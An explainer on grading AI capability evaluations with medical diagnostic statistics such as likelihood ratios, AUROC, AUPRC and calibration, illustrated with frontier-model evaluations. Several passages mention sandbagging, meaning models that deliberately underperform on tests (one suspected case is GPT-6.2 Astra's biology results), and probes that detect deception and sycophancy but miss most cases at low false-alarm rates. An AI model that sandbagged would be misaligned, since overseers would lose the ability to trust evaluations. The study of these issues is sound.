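# Measuring how well a capability evaluation separates cases from controls, and what it adds to a baseline

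## Cases, controls and what an evaluation is asked to tell apart

A capability evaluation gives an AI model a score meant to show whether, or how well, the model can do something, such as find a security flaw in a web browser or speed up the training of another model. The score is useful to the extent that it separates models that have the capability from models that lack it. Over several decades, medical statisticians have worked out how to grade blood tests and scans on the same kind of separation. In their vocabulary, a model that has the capability is a *case*, and a model that lacks it is a *control*.

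Much of the interest in such tests is in whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have skills that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to test for these skills. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. A threat simulation has people attempt a long stretch of an attack in a safe form, some with the model and some without, and compares their success rates.

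An evaluation can score a finished model, a checkpoint (a snapshot that the developer saves partway through training), or one model's ability to do one particular task. Its record of hits and misses on one kind of object may not hold for another. The Forum warns that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may be uninformative before fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a raw model to its uses. Access settings matter too. The cyber scores for the model Astra in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came from a configuration with special access for security work, not from the default product. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organisation that evaluates models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

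### From a graded score to a yes or no

Evaluation scores vary by degree, but most decisions based on them are between two options: a developer releases a model or holds it back, and switches on a costly safeguard or leaves it off. Developers therefore write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks, and assessors have to decide which side of a threshold a model is on. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. Models that reach High capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models that reach Critical capability also need them during development. Governments want clear results for a related reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe evaluations as coordination points for governance: when a result raises a safety concern, people who disagree about much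 else can cite it in arguing for a requirement or a restriction.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much can depend on how evaluation results are interpreted. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on preliminary evaluations and expert judgement. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected contamination (test material leaked into the training data), so it also built a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, Astra had also combined previously unknown flaws to fully compromise a hardened browser. OpenAI then declared that the model had met the Critical threshold. It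 had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

These readings are now routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company takes a model from research to internal use to external release, evaluating the model and its safeguards at each stage and requiring a safety review before the next.

A yes-or-no result throws information away. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts on an internal test with recent browser vulnerabilities, compared with 50.5% for the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for the older GPT-6 Astra. All three models have the same Critical rating. On AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and Sol does not, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2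 Astra and Sol*.

It is also not always clear where on the scale the cutoff lies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least groups its evaluations under the threshold they bear on. The blogger thezvi complains that the numbers on Anthropic's biological tests go up and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without stating what number would have been enough. Without a stated cutoff, nobody can work out the rule's error rate, though thezvi grants that most of the resulting decisions have been good.

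### Who counts as a case

Grading an evaluation requires knowing which models really are cases. The *reference standard* is the independent procedure that determines this, as a biopsy might be used to check the result of a scan. Candidate reference standards for AI capabilities are costly and imperfect, and a benchmark cannot serve as its own reference.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. Still, a model could test positive on protocol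 writing and be a control if the capability in question is getting a novice through the laboratory work.

The definition of a case can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a developer changes a threshold, a model can go from case to control without itself changing, and error rates measured against the old threshold no longer apply.

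### One test, worked through

Take an evaluation with a graded score, and suppose the developer picks a cut-off on the scale. A model that scores at or above the cut-off is positive, and any other model is negative. (People use "threshold" both for this cut-off and for the capability threshold in a safety framework. The capability threshold defines what a case is; the cut-off is only a way of guessing who is one.)

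Two numbers describe how the evaluation performs at that cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases that it flags as positive. *Specificity* is the share of controls that it leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Let both be 0.8. A third number, *prevalence*, belongs to the population and not to the test: it is the share of cases among the models to which the developer applies the evaluation. Let it be 10%. For 1,000 imaginary models the results are these:

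| | Cases | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 positive models, 80 are cases, which is about 31% rather than the 80% many people expect. The share is this low because there are nine controls for every case, so the 20% of controls that test positive amount to 180 models, compared with 80 positive cases. Of the 740 negative models, 20 are cases, or 2.7%. Raw accuracy is a poor guide when cases are rare. The evaluation classifies 800 of the 1,000 models correctly, but calling every model a control without testing any would get 900 right.

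There is a quicker way to the 31%. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more probable that result is among cases than among controls. For a positive result it is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a negative result it is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Now write Bayes' rule once for "case" and once for "control", and divide the first equation by the second. The overall probability of the result appears in both and cancels, which leaves

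$$\frac{P(\text{case}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{control}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{case})}{P(\text{control})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{control})}$$

The odds after the result equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A positive result raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. A negative result lowers them to 1 to 36, which is a probability of 1/37, or 2.7%.

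The odds form shows how much the final probability depends on the starting one. A positive result from the same evaluation raises the probability of being a case to only 3.9% when prevalence is 1%, but to 80% when prevalence is 50%. For a single new model, the prior probability of being a case takes the place of prevalence, and it can be very high. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the successor to a model with a Critical rating is itself Critical. A negative result then lowers the probability to 69%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

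The sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 depend on the cut-off as well as on the evaluation itself. If scores among cases and among controls follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off sits halfway between their centres, raising it by half a standard deviation lowers sensitivity to about 0.63 and raises specificity to about 0.91. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then about 7. Lowering the cut-off by the same amount instead gives a sensitivity of about 0.91, a specificity of about 0.63 and a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

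Each exact score also has its own likelihood ratio. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores exactly at the original cut-off has a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, while one that scores two standard deviations above it has a ratio of about 29. The figure of 4 is the ratio for all positive results pooled together.

### Why a positive and a negative may differ in strength

In the running example, passes and failures are equally strong evidence, which is probably not true of real capability evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart argue that success on a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failure is weak evidence of inability, because better prompts, tools or training might have brought the capability out. Their best example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. With new supporting tools from a project called Naptime,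 the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. With any cut-off between 5% and 71%, the new tools would have changed the model's result from negative to positive.

In the terms above, they are describing a test with high specificity and poor sensitivity. If, for illustration, specificity is 0.99 and sensitivity is 0.3, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises a 10% prior to 77%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 and lowers the same prior only to 7%.

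A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would lower sensitivity further. thezvi suspects, on indirect evidence, that something like this happened in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results. Success is also firmer evidence that a model can do the task than that it has the capability a framework names. A model that saw the answers in training can pass without the skill, and OpenAI looked for fresh vulnerabilities because of this concern. Barnett and Thiergart concede that test tasks are only proxies for real-world tasks.

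### Five questions about the same test

People can mean several things by a "good" evaluation, and an evaluation can be good in one sense and bad in another, so its sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off are not enough to show whether it is good.

One question is whether the score ranks cases above controls. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the answer. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counted as half.

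Or they may want to know whether the probabilities are right. Suppose the developer tunes the evaluation on a collection that is half cases and half controls, finds that 80% of positives are cases, and then reports every positive as 80% likely to be a case. In the population of 1,000 models, only 31% of positives are cases. The evaluation still ranks models equally well, but its stated probabilities are far too high. It lacks *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

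Ranking measures do not show how much information a result provides. They count a case that scores slightly above a control the same as one that scores far above it, although the likelihood ratios may be 1 and 29. To measure the information, analysts can take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, average it over results and express it in bits.

Whether an evaluation improves a developer's decisions depends on its error rates and on how likely a model must be to be a case before the developer adds a safeguard. At 10% prevalence, a model in the running example has a 31% probability of being a case after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one. A developer that adds the safeguard only above 50% would never add it, so the test is of no use to that developer. A more cautious developer that acts above 5% would, without the test, have to put the safeguard on all 1,000 models. With the test,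 it can leave 740 alone, though 20 of those are cases.

The fifth question is what the evaluation adds to what the developer already knew. Suppose a model has tested positive on the running test, giving it a 31% probability of being a case, and the developer runs a second evaluation that also has sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. If the two evaluations make errors independently among both cases and controls, a second positive multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and raises the probability to 64%. If the second evaluation flags exactly the same models as the first, the probability stays at 31%. The second evaluation's two-by-two table is identical in both situations, so studying that evaluation alone can't show how much it adds to the first.

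For AI models, the obvious baseline is general capability. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmarks into one number, even though several other tests separate them considerably. A specialised evaluation could add information in such a case, but it might add almost nothing if its scores merely rose and fell with the index. Disagreement between evaluations is harder to interpret. On biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Each set of tests may capture information that the other misses, or one may be noisy. Finding out which requires models that someone has classified as cases or controls by other means.

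## Ranking cases above controls with AUROC and related measures

Suppose this sorting divides eight models into four cases and four controls. A new evaluation scores the cases 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the controls 8, 5, 3 and 2. No cut-off separates the two groups cleanly. A cut-off of 6 flags three cases and one control. Lowering it to 4 flags the last case, but also a second control.

The *ROC curve* shows all of these trade-offs at once. (The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar work in the Second World War.) To draw it, start with a cut-off so high that no model passes, then lower it past one score at a time:

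| Cut-off | Model that now passes | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Case | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | Control | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | Case | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Case | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Control | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Case | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Control | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Control | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase when plotted with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. The staircase goes up for every case and to the right for every control. If the evaluation separated the groups perfectly, the staircase would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores were unrelated to the capability, it would stay close to the diagonal, where cases and controls pass at the same rate.

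AUROC is the area under this curve. Each control adds a column a quarter of a unit wide, whose height is the share of cases that outscored that control. One of the four cases outscored the control with a score of 8, three outscored the control with a score of 5, and all four outscored the remaining two controls. The AUROC is the average of 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, which is 0.75.

### Counting pairs

The same number comes out without a curve. Match every case with every control, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and count the pairs in which the case has the higher score. The control with a score of 8 beats three cases and the control with 5 beats one, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and 12/16 is 0.75. In general, with $n_1$ cases scoring $s_i$ and $n_0$ controls scoring $r_j$,

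$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i>r_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=r_j)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out, this is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs. Statisticians use U to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another, and they usually get it from ranks. Ranked from lowest to highest, the four cases are in places 3, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 22. Four cases in the bottom four places would have added up to 10. The difference is 12, the number of correctly ordered pairs.

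Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that cases tend to score lower than controls, which could happen if the capable models were deliberately underperforming.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) also interprets AUROC as the average sensitivity when every false-positive rate is equally likely. Hand gives another version for screening, where someone can follow up only a fixed share of the population. If every share is equally likely, average sensitivity is half the prevalence plus AUROC times the proportion of controls. For the eight models, that is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, so an institute that examined the top scorers first, without knowing how many it would have time for, could expect to reach 62.5% of the cases.

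Ties matter when the result is only pass or fail, because most pairs may then be tied. A pair is in the right order if the case passes and the control fails. If both pass or both fail, the pair counts as half. The AUROC then equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The running example from the previous section, with both at 0.8, therefore has an AUROC of 0.80 as a pass-or-fail test. If its scores follow the two bell curves assumed there, the graded scores have an AUROC of about 0.88. The pass-or-fail figure is lower because reporting only which side of the cut-off a model fell on loses ranking information.

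### Prevalence and scale drop out

If we replace each of the four controls with nine models that have that control's score, there are 36 controls and prevalence is 10%. Of the 144 case-control pairs, 108 are in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.75. But at a cut-off of 6, the evaluation now flags three cases and nine controls, so the share of flagged models that are cases falls from 75% to 25%.

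This helps anyone who has to compare evaluations before knowing where developers will use them, but it holds only if the new controls score like the old ones. Adding a batch of small, weak models to the controls would raise AUROC, because nearly every case outscores them, but the evaluation would be no better at separating the models that are hard to classify.

Researchers often choose AUROC because it also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how well a reasoning model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC allowed them to compare signals such as the model's stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, and the share of repeated answers that agree, which can take only a few values. In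 mathematics, stated confidence from one attempt had an average AUROC of 0.71, and averaging it over up to eight attempts raised this to 0.81. Combining stated confidence with agreement gave 0.84 from two attempts.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) had a similar reason in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The zero point of each probe's scores depended on how they had fitted it, so no single cut-off would have been fair to all the probes.

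Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can't show whether the numbers are usable as they stand. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a surgeon who followed the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly had cancer. Likewise, a capability evaluation with a high AUROC may have no sensible cut-off, or a cut-off chosen on one set of models may fail on the next.

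### Two tests with the same area

AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so it also doesn't show where on the curve an evaluation does well. For example, a pass-or-fail test with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99 has the same AUROC as one with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.50. The AUROC of a pass-or-fail test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.745 in both cases.

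Test A can rule a capability in, and test B can rule it out. A positive result on test A has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises a 10% prior to 85%, while a negative result only lowers it to 5.3%. A positive result on test B has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the same prior to 18%, while a negative result lowers it to 0.2%. A developer seeking grounds to release a model without an expensive safeguard would therefore learn much more from running test B. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that success is strong evidence of a capability and failure is weak evidence against it, many existing capability evaluations resemble test A.

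With straight lines joining each test's single point to the corners of the plot, the two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 34%. A has the higher sensitivity below that rate, and B has the higher sensitivity above it. Hand argues that crossing is common because people mostly compare classifiers that perform about equally well, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best throughout. When curves cross, the evaluation with the larger area may be worse at almost every cut-off that anyone would use.

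Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on 500 high-stakes and 500 low-stakes prompts of the same kind as the training data. One probe, which scores text using the difference between the average activations of the two groups, had an AUROC of 0.962. Another, which fits a boundary between the groups by logistic regression and uses only the last token (the last word or piece of a word), had an AUROC of 0.968. These AUROCs are nearly equal, but when the cut-off was set so that only 1% of low-stakes prompts triggered a false alarm, the first probe flagged 199 of the high-stakes prompts (39.8%) and the second flagged 342 (68.4%).

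### Looking at part of the curve

Those last figures report *sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate*. The evaluator chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, finds the cut-off that produces it, and reports the share of cases above that cut-off. This measure suits monitoring, where a system scans a very large number of conversations and people have time to read only a few. It can also rank probes differently from AUROC. On real conversations unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's probe with the highest AUROC (0.774) caught 5.1% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.755 caught 7.3%. Neither would be much use as an alarm at that setting, which is hard to guess from their AUROCs.

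Bajwa and Poesio leave this measure out wherever a test set has fewer than 100 negatives, their equivalent of controls, because with $n$ controls the false-positive rate can only be 0, 1/$n$, 2/$n$ and so on. One of their deception sets has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 3.7% and no cut-off gives 1%.

A cut-off that flags none of the 27 honest examples is weak evidence of a false-positive rate under 1%, because a probe with a true rate of 10% would also flag none of them about 6% of the time. AUROC doesn't require estimating such a low rate. It compares every case with every control, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 pairs on this set. The researchers report AUROCs for all five of their probes on it, though with wide confidence intervals (from 0.70 to 0.93 for the weakest).

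Measuring sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate requires at least 100 controls, and the estimate is still imprecise with that many. With 100 controls, a 1% rate means one false alarm, so the cut-off depends entirely on the one or two highest-scoring controls. Even with 500, only five controls may score above the cut-off. Bajwa and Poesio give confidence intervals for AUROC but none for these sensitivities, so the gap between 5.1% and 7.3% deserves some caution, though the gap between 39.8% and 68.4% is too large to dismiss in the same way.

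The floor is a serious obstacle for capability evaluations that classify whole models. Few developers could assemble a hundred distinct models that are known to lack a capability but are still strong enough to be worth testing. Individual tasks and conversations are much easier to collect in such numbers, but error rates measured on them are not error rates for models.

*Partial AUROC* is the area under only the part of the curve that matters to the user, such as where the false-positive rate is below 10%. Dividing this area by the width of that range of false-positive rates gives the average sensitivity there. With the curves drawn as straight lines, the average is about 0.50 for test A and about 0.10 for test B, so partial AUROC distinguishes two tests that the full AUROC cannot.

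Partial AUROC requires choosing which part of the curve to include, and Van Calster and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to do so. They argue that wanting to find 90% of cancers isn't enough to justify requiring 90% sensitivity, because whether that is reasonable also depends on how many false alarms result and how common cancer is. They still compute the measure for ADNEX, using only the part of the curve with sensitivity above 0.8, and get 0.14. This is hard to interpret without knowing that the largest possible value is 0.2, so specificity over that range averages about 0.7. Partial AUROC also lacks AUROC's simple interpretation as the proportion of case-control pairs in which the case ranks higher.

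### Precision, accuracy and F1

Other measures do depend on prevalence. *Precision* is the share of positives that are cases, the 31% in the previous section's table. Sensitivity is called *recall* in this context. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off falls, and the area under it is abbreviated AUPRC. The exact area is awkward to compute, so people often use *average precision* instead. They go down the ranking, record the precision each time a case appears, and average the results.

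For the eight models, the precisions at the successive cases are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and average precision is 0.77. With nine copies of each control, the precisions are 1/1, 2/11, 3/12 and 4/22, and average precision falls to 0.40, although the ranking is no worse. Random scores in a large sample would have an average precision of about 0.50 at the first prevalence and about 0.10 at the second. An AUPRC reported without the prevalence is therefore close to meaningless, and AUPRCs from collections with different prevalences are not comparable.

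*Accuracy* is the share of all models that the evaluation classifies correctly at a given cut-off. *F1* combines precision and sensitivity in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. In counts it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here is how the two measures grade tests A and B at three levels of prevalence:

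| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% cases | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, 50% cases | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Accuracy, 90% cases | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| F1, 10% cases | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| F1, 50% cases | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| F1, 90% cases | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Neither test changes from row to row. By accuracy, A is far better when cases are rare, far worse when they are common, and exactly equal in between. F1 also switches from A to B, but it already favors B at 50%. F1 ignores true negatives, so it is the same whether a test correctly clears 900 controls or nine million. That may be acceptable for a search engine, where no one counts the pages it correctly leaves out. In a capability evaluation, however, correctly clearing a model is valuable because the developer can release it without an unnecessary safeguard.

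Accuracy can also reward false probabilities. In the running example, the cautious developer, which acts on any probability above 5%, classifies 80% of models correctly. If the evaluator falsely reported a 1% probability for every model, that developer would flag nothing and its accuracy would rise to 90%. Statisticians call a measure *proper* if replacing correct probabilities with wrong ones cannot improve the score on average, so accuracy at this threshold is not proper.

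Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures for two properties: whether the measure is proper, and whether it covers only statistical performance or only the value of decisions, with the consequences of errors properly counted. In the published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), F1 was the only measure with neither property. They recommend that everyone report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness for decisions, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and for controls.

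### Whether AUROC misleads when cases are rare

Many writers on machine learning advise against AUROC when one group is much larger than the other. With graded scores, the running example has an AUROC of about 0.88, which looks good, but at 1% prevalence and the usual cut-off, about 96% of its positives are false alarms. Because AUROC is the same at every prevalence, critics conclude that it makes the evaluation look better than it is. They usually recommend AUPRC, which falls as cases become rarer. Some add that AUROC doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is.

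Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. It measures how well scores separate cases from controls, and that separation is the same at any prevalence. It does not measure the consequences of misclassification. AUPRC tends to be lower when cases are rare because it measures something else, so a lower AUPRC does not show that AUROC is an overestimate. They grant that no AUROC, however high, is enough to establish that a model is useful, whatever the prevalence.

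*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) challenges the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing classifiers when cases are rare, and derives exactly how the two areas differ. AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate when each case's score is used in turn as the cut-off. For AUPRC, each of these rates is divided by the share of all models that score above the cut-off before averaging. The average is then multiplied by the share of controls and subtracted from one. Because few models score above a high cut-off, the division makes a false positive near the top of the ranking count for much more than one near the bottom.

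In order of score, the eight models run case, control, case, case, control, case, control, control. A control ranks directly above a case in two places, once with scores of 8 and 7 and once with scores of 5 and 4. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.77 to 0.85, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.80. McDermott and colleagues prove that in general every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, while swaps higher in the ranking raise AUPRC more, whatever the prevalence.

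They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the cases are. AUPRC suits a chemist who can test only a handful of candidate molecules and wants few false positives at the top of the list. When missing a case is the more serious error, as in cancer screening, the cases with low scores matter most, and AUPRC gives them the least weight.

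Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are usually closer to cancer screening, because a developer would release a capable model without safeguards if it ranked near the bottom. AUROC only partly solves this problem, since it weights all mistakes equally and the developer would want mistakes near the bottom to count more. An evaluator with the budget to send three models out of fifty to an expert red team would be in the chemist's position, and could reasonably prefer AUPRC.

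Another drawback of AUPRC is that optimising it can favour groups with a higher prevalence of cases. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. When they optimised AUROC, the ranking improved in both groups. When they optimised AUPRC, nearly all of the improvement went to the group with 5% cases, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the other group got worse. The effect was milder and sometimes absent on four real datasets, where the groups differed less in prevalence. An evaluator who tunes a test for AUPRC on a mix of large and small AI models might likewise improve the ranking mainly among the large ones, if cases are more common there.

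McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for rare cases. Of these, 167 cite nothing to support the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it. The source credited most often argues that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative when cases are rare, which is a different and more defensible claim than that the area under them is a better measure.

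The critics are right that a reader who sees an AUROC of 0.88 may well assume that a positive result is probably correct, which can be badly wrong for rare capabilities. The direct remedy is to report precision at the planned cut-off and the expected prevalence. AUPRC instead averages precision over many cut-offs that nobody will use, at whatever prevalence the test collection has.

### The charge of incoherence

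Hand's objection, which is more fundamental than crossing curves and applies however rare cases are, is that AUROC weighs misses against false alarms differently for different evaluations. A user who knows how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can pick the cut-off with the lowest total loss. A user who doesn't know this ratio can compute the lowest loss for each possible ratio and average them, giving more weight to likelier ratios. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, but its weights come from the evaluation's own distribution of scores, so evaluations with different distributions get different weights. In effect, AUROC might treat a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm for one evaluation and twice as bad for another, though the harm from missing a dangerous model is the same whichever test missed it. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers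 whose units depend on the person.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, answer that the trouble comes from assuming that users always find the best cut-off. They replace that assumption with a cut-off equal to the score of a randomly chosen item, and they treat all splits of cost between the two errors as equally likely. When cases and controls carry equal weight overall, the expected loss is then

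$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}+\frac14$$

which is the same formula for every evaluation. A higher AUROC always means a lower loss, and the incoherence is gone.

Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under this scheme, though, because a random cut-off often lands in the middle of the cases or the controls. Flach and colleagues defend the scheme by arguing that it is too optimistic to assume users always find the best cut-off, since the best cut-off on one dataset may not be best on the next. That is a fair criticism of Hand, but choosing cut-offs at random is still unrealistic. Their argument restores AUROC as a consistent measure of loss, but a careful developer would face a different loss.

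Neither side disputes that AUROC is the probability that a random case outranks a random control. Flach and colleagues stress that this probability does not depend on misclassification costs, and Hand lists this interpretation among AUROC's attractions. His criticism applies to using AUROC to decide which evaluation would lead to less harm from errors.

Hand proposes the *H measure* for that purpose. It also averages the lowest loss over possible cost ratios, but uses weights fixed in advance for every evaluation. He shows that it can put classifiers in a different order from AUROC. His original default gives most weight to roughly equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), by Hand and a co-author, revises the default with heavily unbalanced data in mind. Hand advises researchers who have their own view of the likely costs to base the weights on that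 view, and to report the standard H measure as well so that others can compare results.

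## Calibration, or whether stated probabilities match frequencies

A ranking is enough for an institute that only wants to know which models to examine first. But a developer deciding whether a particular model needs a safeguard wants the probability that the model is a case. A raw score, such as 62 solved challenges out of 100, is not that probability, and a probability converted from it can be wrong even when the ranking is excellent.

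### From a score to a probability

The usual tool is logistic regression. An evaluator takes models that a reference standard has already labelled as cases or controls, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds of being a case rises in a straight line with the score $s$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+bs$$

Fitting means finding the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. The slope $b$ sets how quickly the probability rises with the score, and the intercept $a$ moves all the probabilities up or down together.

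Suppose the evaluator fits this line to the running example, on a large sample that is half cases and half controls, and measures scores in standard deviations above the original cut-off. Then $a$ is 0 and $b$ is about 1.68. A model at the cut-off gets a probability of 50%, one 0.82 standard deviations above it gets 80%, and one two standard deviations above it gets 97%. The straight line is exactly right here because the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. With other distributions, the true relationship is curved, so the fitted probabilities are wrong over some range of scores.

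In a very small sample, such as a dozen labelled AI models, every case may outscore every control by luck. A steeper line then always fits the labels better, so $b$ grows without limit and the probabilities all go to 0 or 1.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration and use them to assess ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model from the previous section. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour.

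*Mean calibration* requires the average stated probability to equal the share of cases. ADNEX's probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, and 23% more than that occurred (95% confidence interval 17% to 29%). The *calibration intercept* measures the same error as the constant that must be added to every log odds to make the totals agree. For ADNEX it is 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a stated 10% should have been about 20%, and a stated 50% about 69%.

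An average can be right because errors in opposite directions cancel, so *weak calibration* also requires the probabilities to have the right spread. To check this, an evaluator runs a second logistic regression that predicts true status from the log odds of the stated probability. The coefficient is the *calibration slope*. A slope of 1 means the spread is right, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, for example, 75% of the models given a probability of 90% would be cases, as would 25% of those given 10%. A low slope is a common sign of overfitting, where a formula has been fitted to chance patterns in its sample. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so its spread was about right, and its main error was that its probabilities were too low.

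*Moderate calibration* requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at every level. For example, 30% of the models given a probability of 30% should be cases. Evaluators check this with a *calibration curve*, which plots the observed share of cases against the stated probability. If calibration is perfect, the curve lies on the diagonal. To draw the curve, evaluators either sort the predictions into groups, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth line through the individual results. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal.

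*Strong calibration* requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of the characteristics used to calculate them, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. Moderately calibrated probabilities can still be badly wrong for subgroups. Among AI models given a probability of 30%, 30% may be cases overall, but 50% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. A developer who relied on the 30% would underestimate the risk from the large models. Separate calibration curves for subgroups would reveal this, and Van Calster and colleagues draw such curves for ADNEX by menopausal status.

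### Calibration error, the Brier score and the log score

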